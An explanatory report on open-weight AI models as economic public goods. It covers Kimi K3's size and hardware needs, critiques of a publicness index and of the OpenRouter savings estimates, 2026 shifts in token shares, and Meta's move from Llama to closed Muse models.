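# Open-weight AI models as public goods: value, spread, norms and risk

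## Model weights and public goods

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known ones are language models, which write text and computer code: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Training a leading model is expensive. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. Copying a finished model costs very little, and one user's copy leaves everybody else's intact. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can practicably be kept from using it, as with street lighting and weather forecasts. Only some parts of what people loosely call an open-weight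 "model" meet this definition.

### What a developer releases

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a relatively short program that combines them. During training, the program predicts the next token in a passage (a token is roughly a short word, and is the unit by which developers measure and price model use). The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights determine how the model behaves, although almost no individual weight has a meaning that a person could identify.

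Kimi K3 is an example of an open-weight release. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description that accompanies the files. To run it, a user installs a free serving program such as vLLM and types one command, which Moonshot AI provides on the download page. The program fetches the files and loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The user's own machines can then answer requests. They split the incoming text into tokens, pass these through the model's 93 layers, compute a probability for each of the about 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary, pick one, add it to the text and repeat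 the process. Running a trained model to produce output in this way is called inference. Moonshot AI takes no part in it and does not need to know that it is happening.

Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as a hospital's discharge letters, and adjusts the weights to suit that kind of text. A variant that takes less computation freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on that modifies their effect. Users can do this work on hardware they control, so sensitive examples can stay on site, an advantage that NTIA thought particularly relevant to health care and education. Other users only compress a model, as the chipmaker AMD did when it stored an earlier Moonshot model in a 4-bit format and published the result under its own name as *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905-MXFP4*. A model made by fine-tuning,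 compressing or otherwise adapting another is a derivative of it, and others can download the derivative and adapt it again.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, does not require the original's weights. It therefore also works, up to a point, on closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Customers of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini send text to the developer's service and get text back. The developer can set a price, refuse a customer or replace the model overnight.

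Lv reported that Moonshot AI advertised K3 as the first open-source model of its size. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with code, information about training data and freedom of use, as well as weights. The K3 licence covers weights, configuration files, code and documentation. It does not list training data, and it places conditions on some commercial users. K3 is therefore an open-weight model, which means only that others can download and run its weights, whatever the licence terms or the disclosure of data.

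Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, object to any single scale of openness. They divide an AI system into seven components, each of which can be more or less open: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational control and records, and the people involved. They criticize American policy documents, including NTIA's report, for treating openness as almost entirely a matter of releasing weights. That criticism is fair with regard to transparency, but the weights still deserve the attention in economic analysis because they hold the result of expensive training, and anyone who has the file can avoid that expense.

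### Rivalry and excludability

Paul Samuelson stated the theory of public goods mathematically in a 1954 paper. The total amount *X* of a private good such as bread is the sum of what each person consumes, *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, so a bigger share for one person leaves less for the rest. With a collective good, each person consumes the whole amount, so *X* = *x*ᵢ for every person *i*. Samuelson wrote that one person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption ..." (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*).

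The second half of that definition came from Richard Musgrave. In a 1941 footnote, he observed that people will try to pay as little as possible towards a service if they know they can't be excluded from it. For years economists conflated this point with Samuelson's. Desmarais-Tremblay shows that Musgrave did not set out the two criteria side by side until 1969. The four-way table that most textbooks now print followed in 1973.

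Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the definitions that best suit software. A good is rival if one person's use precludes another's and nonrival if it in no way limits another's. Rivalry is a purely technological attribute. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it, which depends on both technology and law. Romer's example is program code, which anyone can copy unless encryption or a legal ban on copying makes it excludable.

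| | Excludable | Nonexcludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread, a car | Common-pool resource: a fishing ground, a groundwater basin |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: a half-empty cinema, a television channel behind a password | Public good: street lighting, a weather forecast |

Both properties come in degrees. The cinema is nonrival only until it fills up. Romer argues that a design can be treated as independent of any physical object, even though it is always stored on something like paper or a disk, provided that copying it costs a trivial amount compared with creating it.

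### The layers of a model

The weight file is clearly nonrival in Romer's sense. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. Downloading it creates a second complete copy without degrading either one.

Whether a model is excludable depends on what its developer does. While the weights stay on the developer's own servers, the model is nonrival but excludable, much like a club good for paying customers. Publishing the weights removes the technical barrier but leaves the legal one. The K3 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, but a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before it uses K3 commercially. The clause probably binds large cloud companies, which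 are easy to identify, have legal departments and have something to lose. It doesn't apply to a student with a copy on a disk, whose use would be very hard to police anyway. The same weights are therefore close to a public good for the student and a club good for the cloud company.

Inference is rival. A GPU has a fixed capacity, and the part of it that generates one user's tokens is not generating anybody else's. Serving programs handle many requests at a time on the same chips, which postpones congestion without abolishing it. Romer has a formula for goods that combine the two kinds of input. Write *A* for the nonrival input and *X* for the rival ones, here the weights on one side and the chips, electricity and staff on the other. Then

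*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

Doubling the number of machines running a model doubles the output, and nobody has to train the model again. Romer's example is a disk-drive maker that doubles its output by building a second factory from the same design. A price that only covers running costs therefore leaves nothing for training, which is one reason goods of this kind are underfunded.

How much of the rival input a model needs is a matter of arithmetic. The memory that holds the weights equals their number times the bits for each, divided by eight to give bytes:

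- 7 billion weights at 16 bits: 7 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 × 10⁹ bytes, or 14 gigabytes (GB).
- 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits: 2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The second model has 400 times as many weights but needs only 100 times the memory, because each weight takes a quarter of the space. K3's actual download is somewhat larger than this calculation gives. Its 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, which brings the size to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 TB. The rest of the difference presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot AI keeps at higher precision.

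A 14 GB model just fits on a gaming graphics card with 16 GB of memory and fits comfortably on one with 24 GB. At 4 bits the same model shrinks to 3.5 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop. A hobbyist would need 65 of the 24 GB cards to hold all 1.56 TB of K3, plus working memory for each conversation, so in practice the model requires data-centre equipment. Vast.ai's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, says that one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 chips can run the model, but that owning such a machine is beyond many teams. Each chip has about 288 GB of memory, for a total of about 2.3 TB. Hyperstack, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more accelerators; that larger number is for running the model efficiently.

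K3 sends each token to only 16 of its 896 specialised blocks, so it uses about 104 billion weights at a time, less than 4 per cent of the total. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because all the blocks must stay loaded in case the next token is sent to different ones.

The hardware needed to run K3 costs as much as a house or much more, but this doesn't make the weights excludable in Romer's sense, because their owner is not keeping anyone out. A weather forecast on the radio is likewise a public good even though listeners need a radio. Computing power is a complement to free weights, meaning a product that gains value when another becomes cheaper, and it is very unevenly distributed. NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta expected to own 350,000 NVIDIA H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency warned that free weights could make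 the market look crowded while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and the skilled people.

### The quasi-public-goods argument

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat all these layers together and conclude that language models are quasi-public goods: nonrival over a wide range, excludable to whatever degree the developer chooses, and with large side effects on third parties, which economists call externalities. They measure "publicness" with an index that has three components, each with its own formula:

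- Non-rivalry: *q*\*/(*q*\* + *Q*), where *Q* is the number of users and *q*\* the level of use at which congestion sets in.
- Non-excludability: 1 − *E*, where *E* is the degree of exclusion.
- Net externalities: (*X*⁺ − *X*⁻)/(*X*⁺ + *X*⁻), where *X*⁺ stands for benefits to third parties and *X*⁻ for harms.

The index is a weighted average of the three, and in their calculations the weights are equal.

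In Zhang and Zhang's model, a profit-seeking developer keeps restricting access to its product until the extra profit from doing so today equals what it loses in future users, ideas it could have absorbed from others, and reputation. A planner acting for society would also count the higher prices that customers pay and the benefits that third parties miss. Because the developer ignores both, it excludes more people than is socially best.

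That conclusion depends heavily on one equation, in which harms grow with a product's use and market share and shrink as the developer spends more on safety. The equation has no term for openness. If free weights made misuse easier, it would need another term with the opposite sign, and if that term were large enough, the developer's private choice could be too open. The proof assumes that closing a model harms third parties more than it protects them, which critics of open weights dispute.

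The measured part consists of scores for five families of models:

| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net externalities | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

Some of the inputs are counts, such as website visits, downloads and academic citations. Others are grades that Zhang and Zhang assigned (0 for a proprietary licence, 0.5 for a restricted one and 1 for an open one), and they assumed the capacity figure for four of the five models. The open-weight models' higher score on non-excludability is hardly a finding, since the grade mostly reflects the fact that their weights are free. In the misuse scoring, Llama and Qwen are rated high risk and the three closed models low risk, so the data include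 a harm that the theory omits.

The order at the top is even less reliable. Zhang and Zhang attribute Llama's first place to its externalities, but Qwen scores higher on those. Llama leads because of its non-rivalry score. Qwen does badly on non-rivalry largely because the index counts its 40 million downloads as a load on the system, even though downloading a weight file causes no congestion. If Qwen had Llama's non-rivalry score of 1.00, its index would be (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.87, and it would rank first by a clear margin.

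The policy results come from simulations of an artificial market with 2,000 users. Subsidies for openness raised welfare by 2.5 per cent, and a package of several policies raised it by 13.2 per cent. These figures describe how the simulated market behaves under the paper's assumptions. The classification is the most convincing part of the paper. It is essentially Romer's description of technology as nonrival and partially excludable, but it usefully adds that the degree of exclusion is a business decision, which a developer can revise from one model to the next.

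### Releases without recall

A developer can release the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot recall weights it has already released. When the maker of a closed model discovers a flaw, it changes the model on its own servers, and every customer gets the corrected version with their next request. It can also close the account of someone who abuses the service. The publisher of open weights can do neither. It can delete the files from Hugging Face and post better ones, but copies that others have downloaded stay as they were, and each holder decides whether to replace them. A correction to the original also does not reach models derived from it. If Moonshot AI repaired Kimi K2, AMD's compressed version would need its own repair, and so would every model fine-tuned from Kimi K2.

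This matters most for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weight file. Training builds other safeguards into the weights themselves, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning.

The economic definition of a public good allows for harmful effects. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, describes people's enjoyment of a public good as "positive or negative". A developer that publishes weights cannot keep them from fraudsters, and the fraudsters' victims cannot opt out. Harms spread somewhat less freely than the weights because, like benefits, they require inference on hardware that somebody owns. A person who wants to misuse K3 on private equipment has to buy or rent about eight B300s, and a rental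 company can refuse a customer. A 14 GB model presents no such obstacle, and for large models the obstacle shrinks as chips get cheaper and others produce smaller derivatives.

Waiting has some value because a developer can still publish weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to selected users and then publishes the weights. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. It also depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use that time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

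The comparison with public goods leaves three questions open, and nine cases from 2023 to December 2026 bear on them. The first, about value, is how much free weights are worth to people who must still pay for inference. The second, about provision, is who will pay to train a model that others can get for free, and what the payer gets in return, whether revenue from complements or influence over what others build. The third, about harm, is how much danger a release adds and who can do anything about it once the weights are public.

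## What free weights save buyers: the OpenRouter market

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the weights on its own chips and charges by the token, rather than downloading the weights themselves. Free weights save these buyers money if the open model costs less than a closed one that would do the same job. OpenRouter, an online marketplace that sells access to both kinds of model, publishes enough data on prices and use to check how often this happens.

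### Competition among hosts

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell inference from it. In 2025 buyers could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4 at the same prices, presumably because Anthropic set them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, had 16 hosts, which competed on price, speed and reliability. The hosts did not have to recover the cost of training it, and none could stop another from selling it. If one charged much more than it spent on chips, electricity and staff, its customers could buy the same model elsewhere.

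These examples come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, in which Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to measure the value of this competition. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this gap to competition, but they had no data on what closed models cost to run, so some of it may reflect larger models rather than higher markups. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of price was only −0.23, and small models are cheap to run however many firms offer them.

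OpenRouter gives software developers a single connection to models from many companies. A program sends a request that names a model, and OpenRouter passes it to one of the firms offering that model, by default favouring the cheaper ones. The platform charges a 5.5 per cent fee on the credits customers buy. In November 2025 it served over 4 million developers and offered more than 500 models. Its records leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, contracts companies sign directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and models people run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1 per cent of the inference market.

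### Better and cheaper open models

For each model, Nagle and Yue collected daily figures from May to September 2025 on the tokens customers sent and received and the price at each host. When hosts charged different prices, Nagle and Yue used the lowest one above zero. They also collected each model's scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models. GPQA consists of doctorate-level science questions, MMLU Pro covers knowledge in 14 fields, and LiveCodeBench contains programming puzzles. On LM Arena, people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Because the same model often has different names on different websites, they matched the names with software and checked the doubtful cases and the most heavily used models by hand.

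Closed models processed about 80 per cent of the tokens and earned nearly 96 per cent of the revenue. Over the whole period they cost about six times as much per token as open models. Yet open models averaged 89.6 per cent of the closed models' score on GPQA. In the first half of 2024, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test; a year later, they took 13. Across the benchmarks, the usual delay was three to six months.

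In a regression, open models also got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when Nagle and Yue let the effect of test scores on use differ between open and closed models.

The savings estimate rests on a stricter comparison. Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" in a given week if some open model both scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (0.75 to 0.67) and on LiveCodeBench (0.52 to 0.46), at $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. In a simulation, Nagle and Yue moved all the traffic of each dominated model to an open model that beat it, and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price. Traffic to the other closed models stayed where it was. Several open models often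 qualified as the replacement, so they tried three rules for choosing one:

| Replacement chosen | Change in average price | Change in average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | −66.1% | +19.3% |
| Best ratio of score to price | −71.3% | +16.5% |
| Lowest price | −74.8% | +7.0% |

On average, 92 per cent of the closed models had a better and cheaper open rival, and those closed models accounted for 79 per cent of closed-model tokens. But the simulation used one benchmark at a time, so an open model that scored higher on programming puzzles counted as better on that run even if it scored lower on the other three tests. That would matter to a customer who needs one model for many kinds of task.

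OpenRouter took in about $49 million over the 14 weeks of the simulation, or $182 million at an annual rate. To estimate savings for the whole inference market, Nagle and Yue assumed that buyers elsewhere behave like OpenRouter's customers. They multiplied three estimates of the market's size in 2025 by a low, a middle and a high savings rate:

| Basis for the market estimate | Market in 2025 | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80.0% |
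|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures' surveys | $35.1bn | $20.1bn | $24.8bn | $28.1bn |
| Google's token volumes | $42.7bn | $24.5bn | $30.2bn | $34.2bn |
| OpenAI's revenue from developers | $60.4bn | $34.7bn | $42.6bn | $48.3bn |

The preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year, about 70 per cent of buyers' total spending on inference. The full range is $20.1 to $48.3 billion.

### The $35.1 billion market

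The preferred figure is probably much too high, because it rests on an extrapolated market estimate. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, put spending at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in what Nagle and Yue took to be the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed that the rate of spending grew exponentially, *f*(*t*) = *Ae*^(*kt*), with *t* in years from the start of 2024 and spending in billions of dollars. They chose *A* and *k* so that the total came to 3.5 between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 and to 8.4 between *t* = 1 and *t* = 1.5. This gives *A* ≈ 0.896 and *k* ≈ 2.304, so spending grows tenfold every year. The curve puts $26.7 billion in the second half of 2025, three-quarters of the year's total. Nagle and Yue also report that fitting a straight line to the same two figures would cut the estimate of the 2025 market to $21.2 billion and the saving to $15.0 billion, while a power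 law would cut them to $24.9 billion and $17.6 billion.

The $8.4 billion may be an annual rate rather than a half-year total. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported in its mid-year survey only that spending on access to models had jumped from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, which could mean either. The firm's year-end survey, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), puts such spending at $12.5 billion for all of 2025. If buyers had spent $8.4 billion by June, that would leave only $4.1 billion for the second half of a booming year. The year-end figure is narrower because it covers American companies and leaves out inference sold by cloud companies and independent hosts, but it is still the closest thing to a check on the extrapolation. Taking 70.6 per cent of $12.5 billion gives $8.8 billion, about a third of the headline saving.

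The two larger estimates are inconclusive because each assumes that OpenRouter's share of the whole market is the same as its share of one company's business, which is less than half a per cent in both cases.

### One buyer's bill

A company that uses a billion tokens a month pays $6,000 at $6 per million tokens and $1,000 at $1 per million, so the cheaper model saves it $5,000 a month. Suppose switching models takes $20,000 worth of engineers' time, because they have to rewrite instructions, repeat their tests and deal with cases the new model handles differently. The company recovers this in four months. A smaller company that uses 10 million tokens a month would save $50 a month and need about 33 years to recover the same $20,000.

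The estimate of about $25 billion does not include such switching costs, as Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, points out. They may explain a good deal of what Nagle and Yue observed. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical decision-makers, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier during the past year, 23 per cent had not changed models, and only 11 per cent had changed suppliers. Those who switched did so for better performance and rarely for a lower price. (Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.)

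A company that runs an open model in-house also has to pay for servers, and its cost per token depends on how heavily it uses them. Suppose a suitable server rents for $10,000 a month. If the company processes a billion tokens a month on it, each million costs $10, more than the closed model in the example. At ten billion tokens, the cost falls to $1 per million. Commercial hosts can charge little because they keep their machines busy with requests from many customers.

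The simulation also held token use and hosts' prices fixed, though both would probably change. Some models write much longer answers than others, so a replacement model might use more or fewer tokens than the original. Chips are rival, so if hosts suddenly took over most of the closed models' traffic, their prices would rise until they had installed more chips.

### Why buyers paid more

Benchmark scores can overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. If so, some of the "dominated" closed models were better at their customers' work. One buyer told Menlo Ventures that it had started with Llama and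 DeepSeek for trial projects but moved everything to closed models because the open ones could not keep up.

Buyers also pay for things that no benchmark measures. Nagle and Yue mention safety, consistent style, and a supplier they can hold legally responsible. They also list ignorance of newer models, and a caution they compare to the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Some companies they talked to believed that foreign agents could intercept questions put to a foreign-trained model even when it ran on local machines. Nagle responds to privacy worries by saying that a company can run an open model on its own servers, but that doesn't help a customer who buys the same model through OpenRouter and sends its text to a host it may know little about.

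The $24.8 billion may therefore be money that buyers waste, or it may be what they willingly pay for qualities missing from the data. The paper leaves both readings open. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, leans towards waste when he addresses supporters of the Linux Foundation. The foundation promotes open-source software and employs him as an adviser. The OpenRouter data don't settle which reading is right, because they show what customers chose but not why.

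Some omissions lower the estimate. It leaves out models that people run privately and fine-tuned models. It also excludes what researchers and rival developers learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think these spillovers could be worth more than the direct savings, but they haven't measured them.

### The value of current use

Nagle had worked on a similar problem with Hoffmann and Zhou. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) values programs that have no market price because anyone can copy them for free. According to Nagle and Yue, it does this by estimating what users would have to pay for proprietary substitutes.

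Nagle and Yue estimated how much more OpenRouter users would spend if open models disappeared and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Spending would rise by only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, which is between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year when applied to a $35.1 billion market. This is the estimate to compare with the earlier valuation of software, and it is less than a twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

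It is small partly because few customers used open models in 2025, and partly because closed developers also sold cheap models. Google's Gemini Flash Lite series undercut many open models. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers could have made some of the $24.8 billion saving by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one, so not all of it is due to openness. But their calculation also holds closed models' prices fixed. If Google prices Flash Lite so low because of competition from open models, everyone who buys it benefits from free weights, including people who have never used an open model. Neither of the two savings figures includes that benefit.

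### The market in 2026

By the end of 2026, customers had reversed the pattern that puzzled Nagle and Yue, at least in tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31 per cent of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. These shares imply that a closed-model token cost roughly seven to ten times as much as an open-model one, so the price gap was at least as wide as in 2025.

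Much of the change comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and resend the same files and instructions at every step. In October 2026 the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 19 per cent in December 2025 to 79 per cent in November 2026. Small differences in price matter at these volumes. A single agent operator who changes models can also shift the token count more than thousands of people typing questions, so the open share of tokens overstates the open share of customers or tasks. In the week to 7 December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models combined.

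The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of OpenRouter's findings, attributes only 28 per cent of the fall to customers who moved to cheaper open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Another 33 per cent came from caching, where the host keeps text it has already processed and charges less when an agent sends it again. A further 16 per cent came from a higher proportion of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens.

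Open models did not win this traffic by catching up faster than before. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. A month later it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Nagle and Yue's figure for the first half of 2025 was 13 weeks, or 91 days. The tests differ, but they give no sign that the lag shrank. It may also be longer for some skills, such as cyber-attack.

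Use can change suddenly even when the lag is steady, because many tasks need only a certain level of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. The difference is worth paying for when a task is near the limit of what models can do. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. OpenRouter likewise reports that only a few developers had models that worked well as agents in early 2026, and that open-weight models reached this level during the year.

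Customers with large bills switched to open models within a year once those models could do their work. This suggests that many had stayed with closed models in 2025 because the alternatives were not yet good enough for them, whatever the benchmarks showed, rather than out of habit or brand loyalty. The customers who still pay seven to ten times as much per token for closed models have had cheap alternatives on the same platform for a year, so much of their spending probably buys something they value.

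How far this applies outside OpenRouter is uncertain. Nagle and Yue argued that its customers are unusually willing to try open models, which made their finding of underuse more striking but also implies that 78 per cent overstates the open share of the whole market. On a second platform, run by the software company Vercel, open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Tully and colleagues found that open models had only 11 per cent of the enterprise market in late 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". He also tracks how three hosting companies, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, are doing, because the big cloud companies do not seem to publish how much of their business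 comes from open models.

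## Why a company gives a model away: Meta's Llama

The hosts on OpenRouter can sell open models cheaply because another company has already paid to train them. For several years that company was often Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta published its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, released a closed successor in April 2026, and began publishing weights again that August. Its reasons changed over time, and they help explain when a company will pay for a model that everyone else gets for free.

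### The underfunding problem

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, about what NTIA reported for GPT-4, and 200,000 companies would each gain $1,000 from using it. Together they would gain $200 million, twice the cost, so the model is worth training. But none of them would spend $100 million to gain $1,000.

The companies could split the bill at $500 each, which would leave every one of them $500 better off. But a company that refuses to pay can still use the published weights if the others raise the money, and if the others fall well short, its $500 won't help. Let *n* be the number of users, *v* the model's value to each, *C* its cost, and *p* the chance that one user's payment decides whether anyone trains the model. By paying, a user gains *pv* on average and gives up *C*/*n*, so it pays only if

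*p* > *C*/(*nv*) = 100 million ÷ 200 million = 0.5.

None of the 200,000 companies has close to a 50 per cent chance of deciding whether the model gets made, so each does better by waiting for the others, and it never gets made. A closed developer avoids this problem by shutting out people who don't pay.

Open-source software has the same difficulty, but programmers can get around it by donating their time. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that training a model also takes large amounts of hardware and energy, and asks who will pay for them.

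One company may pay the full cost if it gains enough from doing so. Let *B* be what it gains when other people use its weights, and *R* what it would earn by keeping the weights and selling access. It will train and publish the model if *B* is larger than both *C* and *R*. If it needs the model for its own products, it will spend *C* either way and only has to compare *B* with *R*. The users' $200 million affects this decision only if some of it reaches the company.

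### Motives for release

The most common source of *B* is a complement. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, so it gains whenever a free model leads customers to buy more chips. If Nvidia kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would recover the cost of a $100 million model after $200 million of additional orders. Artzi also suggests a defensive motive: Nvidia is safer when many developers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. That would give Nvidia a reason to support open models in general, as well as its own Nemotron family.

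IBM sells consulting and software. Its Granite models have 30 billion weights or fewer, and many customers run them on their own premises for specific tasks. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by RedMonk, an analyst firm that has IBM as a customer, argues that relying on Granite ties a client more closely to IBM than relying on someone else's model would.

Neither company's models have had many downloads compared with the leaders'. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, counted 30.7 million downloads for Nvidia's models and 8.6 million for IBM's between August 2025 and March 2026. But downloads are a poor measure of whether the spending was worthwhile, since a few large orders for chips or consulting could pay for a model that hobbyists rarely download.

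RedMonk thinks Alibaba develops models partly to bring customers to its cloud business. Other clouds can host its Qwen models too, so Alibaba captures only some of the resulting business. This may be why it released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use in the licence for the 2.4-trillion-weight version, which most customers would have to use through a host.

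Amazon seemed to take the opposite position. In 2025 Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Yet in December 2026 Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model. The most likely reason is that Amazon, like Alibaba, rents out the computers on which people run free models. Its investment in Anthropic is a reason not to release open models, since cheap ones can take customers from a closed developer.

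A company can also give a model away to hold down what its rivals charge. This suits Meta, which earns its money from advertising. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* argues that Meta can constrain OpenAI and Anthropic because it does not depend on selling models. A company can also put pressure on rivals' prices by charging less for a closed model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* recounts that when Meta cut prices with Muse Spark 1.1, which was then closed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that other developers' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins".

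Finally, a developer may want its model to become the standard. If programmers write their tools for Llama, the tools also work inside Meta, and Meta does not have to adapt to a standard that a competitor controls.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta released Llama and Llama 2 in 2023. In July of that year, the Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it (Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* gives the history). Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Meta's models were the base for 44 per cent of the new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count for August 2024.

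Zuckerberg explained the strategy in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler sees its central point as Meta's need for reliable access to the best technology without being locked in to a competitor. Zuckerberg had Apple in mind. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source* reproduces his complaint that the makers of the phones Meta's apps run on tax developers, impose arbitrary rules and block new products. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. In the terms used above, Zuckerberg believed that *B* was large and *R* was close to zero.

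Events in 2025 challenged both beliefs. Meta released Llama 4 in April but never released the weights of its largest version, Behemoth. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter was 37.4 per cent in January, but by August no Llama model was among the month's ten most-used open models, the only ones for which Lambert and Brand had figures. In July Fortune (2025) set out the commercial case against openness, that rivals can copy a powerful model, fine-tune it or turn its core technology into a commodity.

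On 8 April 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark in *Introducing Muse Spark*. According to *Life After Llama*, it was the company's first new model in a year, and it was closed. Meta has since sold access to its Muse models through its own service for software developers. In October, Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects the Muse agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps. By then *R* was clearly no longer close to zero.

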